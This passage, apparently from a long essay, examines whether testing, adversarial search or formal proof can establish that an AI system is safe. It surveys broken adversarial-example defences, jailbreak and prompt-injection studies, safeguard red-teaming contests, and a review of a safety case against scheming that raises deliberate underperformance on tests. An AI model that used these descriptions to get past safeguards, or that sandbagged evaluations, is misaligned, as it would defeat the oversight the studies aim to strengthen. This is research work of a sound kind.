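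All three papers leave room for bounds on probability. Agarwal says that testers can limit the chance of certifying a misaligned system if they stop trying to rule it out completely, and that all current alignment evaluations take this approach. But testers have no direct measurement of alignment with which to check the limit. So these theorems rule out a guarantee that few careful testers claim to offer, and they don't show that a hidden failure is likely.

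### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only whether the system passed each test. Tests of language models can provide more information, because outputs are generated at random according to probabilities that researchers can often measure. Two prompts may both get harmless answers even though the chance of a harmful answer was one in a thousand for one prompt and one in a trillion for the other.

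In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would show an unwanted behaviour in response to each query in a modest sample. They then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to predict the maximum in a much larger set of queries.

The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like the worst flood in a century. For a query with probability $p$ of producing the behaviour, the method calculates $-\ln(-\ln p)$, then fits a straight line relating the highest values to the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third. If that trend continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have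 a probability of $10^{-4}$, and the worst of 100,000 will have about 0.2%. Developers can therefore forecast the behaviour even if every answer they have sampled so far was harmless.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is a substantial improvement on counting passes, but somebody must still name the behaviour in advance, the queries in use must come from the same source as the sample, and the trend must continue. A hidden trigger that raises the probability from practically zero to one in a single jump would leave no trend to extrapolate.

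In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a small language model would produce a particular output on inputs from a precisely defined distribution, when the output was too rare to find by ordinary sampling. One method searched for inputs that produced the output and corrected the estimate for the search, much as Uesato and colleagues had done. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated into its tail. Both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and the search-based method did better than the other. A specific output from a small model is very different from a catastrophic plan by a large one, but the work shows that testers can get a more informative estimate than the $3/N$ bound even when a failure never appears in their sample.

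### Tests as part of a safety case

Test results can also serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other evidence can include facts about how the system works, limits on what it can reach, and the people or programs that watch it. If tests show that a harmful action occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000 uses, and a monitor stops 99% of such actions, then harmful actions get past the monitor in fewer than 3 in a million uses. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the monitor's success rate applies to the failures that the tests missed, which raises the same problem of independence that Butler and Finelli found with multiple programs.

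Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, and that tests show Gemini lacks at least one of them. Trying to show that the model is incapable of such harm, rather than that it is aligned, makes the testing problem smaller, because testers don't have to find a rare trigger for bad conduct if the model couldn't carry it out anyway.

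Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's case that its model was unable to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they said they thought the tests supported much less than the case needed. In their view, the results moderately confirmed that the model performed poorly on the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the abilities needed for scheming in real use.

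The reviewers judged each result by asking whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model incapable of stealth would fail the stealth tests 95% of the time, and a capable one would fail them 10% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the model was incapable of stealth would become 90% confident after seeing it fail. But if a capable model would deliberately fail 90% of the time, the same result would raise their confidence only to 51%. The reviewers refused to assign numbers themselves because the judgements were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They did object that DeepMind had not shown the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

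The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is strong. If an AI could do comparable damage with a single change that its overseers accepted, a test showing that it is bad at stealth would be much less reassuring.

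The reviewers conclude that behavioural tests of a model whose workings are unknown can't alone justify such a high-stakes decision. This is a judgement about how much assurance is needed, based on experience in other safety-critical industries, not a theorem. The arithmetic independently supports it when the acceptable failure rate is far below $3/N$, unless the developers have some other good reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

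## Whether adversarial search or mathematical proof can close the gap

On the concentric spheres, 10 million random tests found no errors, but a search found them easily. Testers could therefore search for failures as attackers do, and trust a system only when a determined search finds nothing. People who build defences for image classifiers have worked roughly this way for about a decade. They have repeatedly reported that attacks on a new defence mostly failed, and then others have broken it.

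### The record of broken defences

By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect them instead, so that a system could decline to answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these detectors. Two caught about 98% of the altered digits that an attacker produced without knowing about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner took the detectors into account, they fooled both every time, with changes to the pictures only about 10% larger. None of the ten withstood an informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

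An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tried such attacks on nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, most of which were claimed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network. A search for adversarial examples usually follows the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the loss. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples themselves. Of these seven, six failed completely and the other failed partly. The designers of one had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

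The two defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training, in which developers search for failures and train the model on what they find. The better one labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when an attacker could change every pixel value by about 3% of its range. That is a poor score, but several of the other defences scored at or near zero.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which almost none had used in 2017 but nearly all used by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen more defences and got past all of them. They had expected one to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right, but its accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

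A more recent case had unusually persuasive evidence behind it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier inspired by the small movements of the human eye. It looks at several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the judgements of its intermediate layers. Changes designed to fool it often looked to people like the target category, which suggested that the classifier was using features people recognise. It also did well against a standard collection of automated attacks.

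Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then designed attacks specifically for this defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They could not test the strongest versions, which combined the method with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. The versions they could test lost most of their robustness.

The table shows the percentage of pictures that some of these defences labelled correctly under attack. The pictures and the permitted changes differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

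| Defence | Designers' figure | After a later adaptive attack | Attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up each picture first | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |
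| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 72% (62% with the released code) | 11% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% | Zhang and colleagues |

The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed list of known attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

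Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On the cases used for comparison, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Simple programs had been far better than people at finding failures in image classifiers. If people are now better, a developer can't run a standard program and treat the result as the worst case.

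### What a failed search shows

When a search finds no faults, the system may have few, or the searcher may not be good enough to find them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no evaluation of this kind can prove a defence robust. At most, it can show that a determined effort to break the defence failed.

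An adversarial search that stops too early can make a weak defence look fairly good. One of the detectors from 2017 measured how much a network's answer varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. It caught 60% of the altered pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt at an adaptive attack. They worked out why the attempt had gone badly, revised the attack, and fooled the detector 98% of the time.

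Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If their search would find such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find the flaw only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 41%. The record above suggests that when designers attack their own defences, their searches are often closer to the 30% case, or worse.

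Researchers can sometimes measure how good a search is. Zhang and colleagues altered a classifier so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checked whether the attack found it. The attack from the original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time, so its failure to break the real defence was weak evidence that the defence worked. Testers can do this for pixel changes because they know how to plant the flaw, but a search that reliably finds planted flaws might still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

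Mistakes in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack had a bug, found by Fort, that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the rules permitted. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the bug is a good reason to check claims that a defence fails as carefully as claims that it works.

### Attack and repair

Defenders of testing can reply that people trust many systems because attacks on them have failed. Nobody has proved that AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, is secure, but people trust it because cryptographers have attacked it in public for more than 25 years without finding a practical way to break it. People also trust web browsers, though less strongly, after a long cycle of attack and repair. If AI systems are developing in the same way, finding a failure should take steadily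 more effort.

Adversarial training has improved. Judging by Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparisons, the best classifiers of 2024 labelled about 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, up from 47% under the same kind of attack in 2018. But this is still far below the reliability people want when a single failure could be a disaster, and it covers only one kind of change to a picture.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried attack and repair on a failure that stood in for a catastrophe. One language model continued pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier rejected any continuation in which somebody seemed to get hurt. The researchers made the classifier so cautious that it also rejected some harmless continuations, including one about a cracked mirror, but this reduced the overall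 quality of the writing only slightly.

Without the filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. Filtering with an early version of the classifier, before adversarial training, reduced this to about 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the team could measure. The team then paid people to write passages that would fool the classifier, and trained it on the ones that did. They also built a tool that suggested wording changes.

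| Average time for a person to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

So after the training, failures took about twice as much effort to find, but the failure rate on ordinary stories didn't fall. The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), they said they had fallen well short. They could still find failures by sampling at random, and some were egregious. An article quoted on a wiki page called *Redwood Research* describes a slightly garbled passage in which a nuclear bomb explodes. The classifier put the chance of violence at 0.75%, just under the 0.8% threshold for rejection. The team added a note to its original announcement, *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial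 Training*, saying that the announcement's tone had been "overly positive".

The project shows that a doubling is a small step, since the team would have needed about eleven more to get from 26 minutes to 1,000 hours. But this was one project with 2022 models, and it isn't always clear what counts as an injury, so the result doesn't show that attack and repair can't work.

Companies have since put much more effort into protecting their products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes filters that check what users send to a Claude model and what it sends back, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. The 183 participants found none in an estimated 3,000 hours, though the prototype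 they tested also refused too many harmless requests. In automated tests of a more practical version, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers had spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on a newer version, and had found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

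The UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But when it tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. This is the best evidence that attacks can be made harder. Two months after the report, researchers at the institute described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters and a filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack set off many warnings as it ran, so a company that watched for suspicious accounts might be able to stop it.

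AI agents have done worse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules while acting as agents. More than 60,000 of the attempts, or about 3%, worked. If each attempt independently had a one-in-thirty chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

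Making jailbreaks take longer helps prevent misuse, since many people who would spend 10 minutes on one won't spend seven hours. But longer jailbreak times provide much less evidence about alignment. The filters block requests in a few named fields where experts can tell whether an answer is dangerous, but they don't change what the model would do with an opportunity nobody has listed. Attackers who want weapons recipes aren't looking for such opportunities.

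The comparison with AES is also weaker than it looks. AES is a short procedure that has hardly changed since its publication, and cryptographers agree on what would count as breaking it. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and much of what people learned by attacking the old model may not apply to the new one. The comparison with browsers holds only for failures that people can survive and repair.

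### A proof for small changes

Some defences rest on a mathematical proof, so their guarantees don't depend on how hard anyone has searched for adversarial examples. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned an ordinary classifier into one whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. The method makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label the classifier gives most often.

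This helps because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who changes the picture slightly moves the whole cloud only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the proportion of copies that receive a given label can't change much, however the classifier behaves.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If an attacker moves the picture a distance $d$, the probability of the top label is still at least

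$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The probability of any other label is at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma\big)$$

The answer can't change until these two are equal, which happens at the distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Suppose the noise is 0.5, the top label has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up has 0.01. The values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so

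$$R = 0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16$$

No attacker can change the answer by moving the picture less than 1.16, however clever the attacker or powerful the computer.

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from a large number of noisy copies, which leaves a small, stated chance that the guarantee is wrong. This is the kind of random testing described in the previous section, and it works here because the classifier's operators generate the noise themselves, so the copies they test come from the same distribution the proof assumes. People who test an AI system before release have no such control over the situations it will meet.

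The guarantee covers rather little. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who spread a distance of 1.16 evenly over all the values would change each by about 0.003, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Changing every value by 3% of its range, as in the attacks on CIFAR-10, would move this picture about ten times as far as the guarantee allows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. A picture that the classifier gets wrong can also have a guarantee, but it only ensures that small changes won't correct the mistake.

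*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proves a similar guarantee for text. Its method removes words from a prompt in various ways and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, the method is guaranteed to catch the same request with a limited amount of misleading text added to the end. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without the added text.

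All these proofs start from an input whose right answer someone knows, or trusts a model to know, and extend that answer to nearby inputs. Alignment has no such set of right answers to start from, and nobody has defined alignment as a property of a system's inputs and outputs that could be proved. The same techniques could prove that a model's answer won't change on nearby inputs, even if the model is pursuing the wrong goal.

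### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a proven upper limit on the probability that it won't.

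Engineers can check a design from an AI they don't trust. Suppose an AI designs a controller for a chemical plant and supplies a proof that the pressure will stay below a certain level. A small program that the engineers understand can check the proof, and they can reject the design if the check fails. The AI's intentions don't matter as long as the engineers use only the controller and the proof covers everything the controller can do. The impossibility theorems from 2026 don't rule this out, because they concern checking arbitrary systems, and here the AI has to produce a design that is easy to check.

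This would be a large improvement on testing, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. But it covers them only as the world model represents them. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million if the world model is accurate, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If nobody can say how likely a disaster would be in that case, the upper limit on the overall chance of a disaster is about 1%. In the earlier example of the factory and the river, a proof would protect the fish only if the specification included them.

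Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this difficulty rules out proofs of safety against the threats people worry about most. Proofs are about symbols, he says, and people can apply them to the physical world only through approximate models and incomplete measurements. Some people have hoped to prove that a DNA synthesizer will never produce anything harmful, but that would require a model that could predict what any sequence would do in a human body, and biologists are nowhere near having one.

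Dalrymple and colleagues know that world models will be imperfect. They suggest using models that include estimates of their own uncertainty, so that the proof can allow for several possible versions of the world, and they expect AI to help build these models. But if the world model is a large neural network, an AI that uses it to search for safe plans may exploit the model's errors, as the planner with billions of plans exploited errors in its rating function.

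Dickson is convincing about DNA and anything else that depends on predicting how people will behave, but less so about narrower engineering problems. Engineers already prove useful things about control software using approximate models of the physics, with safety margins for the error. The same methods could plausibly work for the chemical plant. They would be harder to apply to a general assistant that writes software, gives advice and negotiates with strangers, because its developers would have to specify in advance which effects on all those people are acceptable.

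## Whether larger and more capable models stop failing

According to Premise 1, systems with excellent test scores had failures that were easy to find by searching. Much of the evidence for this comes from models that are tiny by today's standards. If these failures disappear as models grow, adversarial examples may be a weakness of early neural networks, with little bearing on the systems people worry about.

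In a 2018 reply to Yudkowsky quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Paul Christiano said he expected adversarial training to work given enough model capacity and data. He guessed that the smallest network that correctly classifies every slightly altered picture is bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, and therefore needs more training data. Yudkowsky had predicted that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough.

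Christiano had some evidence for his guess. Mądry and his co-authors had reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that a network needs more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Suppose a straight line separates red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, and a disc around each dot represents the changes an attacker may make. The line cuts through some of the discs, and only a curve that bends around them keeps each disc on its own side. A network needs more adjustable weights to draw that curve, and more examples to learn where it should go.

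A model can improve in three ways that are easy to confuse: it may make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs, it may take more time or computing power to attack successfully, or it may have no failures left that anyone can find. The network trained on the concentric spheres made almost no mistakes on ordinary inputs, yet a search easily found errors, so fewer ordinary mistakes are weak evidence that a model resists attack. Premise 1 would stop being true of new models only if searches found nothing, or took so much time or computing power that the failures were no longer easy to find.

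### Fewer ordinary mistakes

There is good evidence that larger models make fewer ordinary mistakes. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes what was then the largest image model of its type. (Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights.) One test measured shape bias, which is how often a model classifies an object by its shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. People go by shape 96% of the time, most image models only 20–30%, and one version of the large model 87%.

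On photographs with added noise, blur and similar defects, the model was also more accurate than a smaller model of the same general design, getting 83.7% right compared with 70.1%.

Commenters on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* disagreed about what the shape result means. One suspected that size wasn't the cause, since developers had changed their designs and training methods at the same time, and some were targeting this benchmark. Another replied that people had predicted the trend long before anyone had the resources to test it, but agreed that such models still have adversarial examples, which will just look less strange to people. The measurements don't show how easy those examples are to find, because they didn't involve a search for failures.

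A more recent result looks more relevant at first. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models and measured how often an "attack" made a model mislabel a picture that it had previously labelled correctly. Attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters:

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

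The formula gives about 42% for a network with 26 million parameters and 20% for one with 1.1 billion. It would give zero at about 35 billion, but the largest model in the study had 2.9 billion, and there is no good reason to expect a straight line to continue that far.

The attacks matter more than the slope here. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged results across six categories of attack. One was random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, and two were geometric patterns laid over the picture. The other three were manipulations involving objects, standard kinds of damage such as blur, and artistic versions of familiar things. None of the attacks used a model's gradients or searched for the change that would do most harm to a particular model on a particular picture. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work.

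This study covers random and natural changes, some of them severe, which is a narrower scope than its title suggests. A model could follow the 13-point trend exactly and still fail on every picture under a gradient-based attack, much as the digit-reading network from 2013 did.

The trend is still good news for systems that nobody attacks, because it suggests that the natural failure rate, the $p$ in the earlier calculation about a billion uses, falls as models grow. But when Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three networks on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns, the networks learned to handle new shapes and rotations of the pattern but not new colours. Under the heaviest pattern they tried on people, even the best models in the comparison got about 13% of pictures wrong that people got right.

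### Attacks that fool people as well

Attacks on adversarially trained networks provide better evidence for Christiano's view. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary network with several adversarially trained versions. They searched for small changes to photographs that would alter each network's answer. They then showed the altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

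The changes that fooled the ordinary network hardly affected people. But changes found by attacking a robustly trained network altered about 90% of people's answers at the largest size allowed. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Letting people look for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

The largest changes had a size of 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. By the same measure, two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move each colour value by about 8% of its range. Random changes of that size don't alter what people see. The search on the robust network had, within the same size limit, changed things people notice, such as the outline of a face.

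Whether an altered picture counts as an adversarial example depends partly on what people see in it. If a picture of a dog is changed so that it looks like a bird to people, they would not consider a network's answer of "bird" a mistake. An attack could change a perfectly robust network's answer only by changing what the picture shows.

Zack Davis, who wrote *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, took this result as a "clue" that developers may be able to remove the squiggles, perhaps with methods that need more computing power. He thought it made adversarial examples weaker evidence against neural networks in general. He also said he was not an expert, and he did not claim that anyone had solved the problem.

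That reading seems fair, with some reservations. Gaziv and colleagues found that it typically took about twice as large a change to confuse people as much as the robust network, so many changes still fool the network but not a person. They had also trained the network to resist small pixel changes, then tested it on larger changes of the same type. A reader of Davis's essay objected that adversarial training requires somebody to specify what an attacker may change and what the right answer is afterwards, which nobody can do confidently for the actions of a very capable AI.

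The experiment also suggests a problem for human supervision. The earlier experiments on people found slight biases, but this one found that a suitable search can change most of their answers. If the same is true of more complicated judgements, a system that searches for outputs people approve of may find ones that exploit errors in their judgement. A reward model that copied human judgement perfectly would have the same errors.

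### The cost of robust image classifiers

Christiano's prediction leaves open how much capacity and data would be enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to work it out for CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted the loss to a formula of the form

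$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. More of either reduces the loss, by less and less each time, and $E$ is what remains when both are unlimited. The values of $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are.

Their best network trained on 300 million pictures to sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories. It labelled 74% of test images correctly under attack, with the same 3% limit on changes to each colour value as in the earlier tests. The formula predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the best network had used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, or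 75 years on a million.

The limit of 90% is about what people would score on the same test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated this by showing people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. One "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse. The test counts a network as wrong when it agrees with people about these pictures, so a network as robust as a person would score about 90%. The best network is 16 points below that level and 26 points below a perfect score. The human study was small, so the exact figure may be off.

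These results partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky, whose predictions did not quite contradict each other. Christiano said that enough capacity and data would probably work, and the curves do rise towards human performance. Yudkowsky said that this wouldn't work with realistic amounts of computing power, and a billionfold increase for a toy problem is not realistic. Yudkowsky's prediction is more relevant to safety, because developers have to build systems with the computers they have.

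But the estimate assumes the training methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computing power, and they concluded that progress depends more on better algorithms and designs than on size.

Adversarial training has also made progress on larger pictures. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) cites a network with a billion parameters that other researchers had adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. It labelled 71% of ImageNet pictures correctly under attack and 84% without one, though the attacker could change the colour values by only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 tests. This was more than 10 points better than earlier work. Carlini had said of the same decade that his field wrote "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That is too harsh on adversarial training, which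 has clearly improved, but it is easier to defend if he meant that the field had not produced a classifier people could trust under attack.

### Language models, attackers and defenders

Language models vary much more in size than image classifiers, so the effect of size should be easier to see. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks had only two possible answers, which made failures simple to count. For example, a model had to decide whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive. The attacker tried to turn a correct answer into a wrong one by adding a short string of text to the input.

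Before any adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another in the same family was easier to fool. On a task that required comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Even the smallest models did well on most of these tasks when not under attack, so their accuracy gave little idea of how they would do under attack.

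Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, which is consistent with Christiano's view, but they used more computing power in total because each example took more to process.

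Training against one attack also protected larger models better against a slightly different one. Howe and colleagues trained models against text added at the end of an input, then tested them with the text in other positions. When it came nine tenths of the way through, the large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones lost much of theirs. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. This last result is the most worrying for a defender who doesn't know what the next attack will look like.

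The attacker can spend more too. Let $D$ be the computing power that goes into adversarial training and $A$ the amount an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs. For each size of model, the results roughly followed

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute for training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute.

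Model size enters the formula through $c$, which was larger for larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a big enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That would give defenders an advantage, but the comparison uses the compute needed for a 2% attack success rate. At that rate, an attacker with 100 different harmful requests would still expect to get about two of them through.

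Howe and colleagues tested small models, mostly on classifying text, so the exact slopes may not apply to a modern assistant. They also tested one family of models on harmful requests, and the larger ones were consistently harder to break. They think this is because those models had already had safety training. Zaremba and colleagues cite a less encouraging comparison, in which language models whose initial training used more computing power tended to do worse on jailbreak tests.

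### A Go program that loses to bad players

Experiments on the board game Go count against the idea that all these models fail because they aren't yet very good at what they do. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play against a fixed copy and learn from the results. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

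The attacking program beats KataGo at Go by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human amateurs can beat the attacking program, so it is not a stronger player overall. People can also learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. Having KataGo look further ahead before each move made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

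Go is about as favourable a setting as a defender could have. The rules are short, everybody agrees who won, and a developer can generate any number of practice games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to use these advantages to defend KataGo. They tested one version trained on positions from the known attack, another trained through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a third with a different type of network. Some withstood the original attack, but the researchers trained new attacking programs that beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring of stones.

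The Go results show that a system can be extremely skilled against ordinary opponents and still make a gross error that a beginner could understand. They also make it seem less likely that patching one example fixes the whole class of errors. But KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, so it rarely met opponents who would build such odd positions. A system with more varied experience, or one that could reason in words about an unfamiliar position, might do better.

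### More time to think

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes such models harder to attack. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not adversarially train either for the tasks.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might try to make it answer 42 to every problem, or add 1 to the correct answer. In another test, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". As the models used more computing power for reasoning, the attacks worked less often, and in many cases the measured success rate fell towards zero.

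Unlike most defences, the extra reasoning worked without anyone telling the model what the attack would look like, and it also improved the model's ordinary answers. On the evidence so far, this is the best reason to think that more capable models could become more robust without a separate patch for every attack.

The exceptions matter a great deal for alignment, though. When Zaremba and colleagues tested requests for harmful help, attackers often found a wording for which a helpful answer did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce their success. Even human judges often disagreed about whether such answers were harmful. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the safety rules to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't make an unclear law clearer. No rule defines "act as people intend" as completely as the rules of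 arithmetic define a correct answer.

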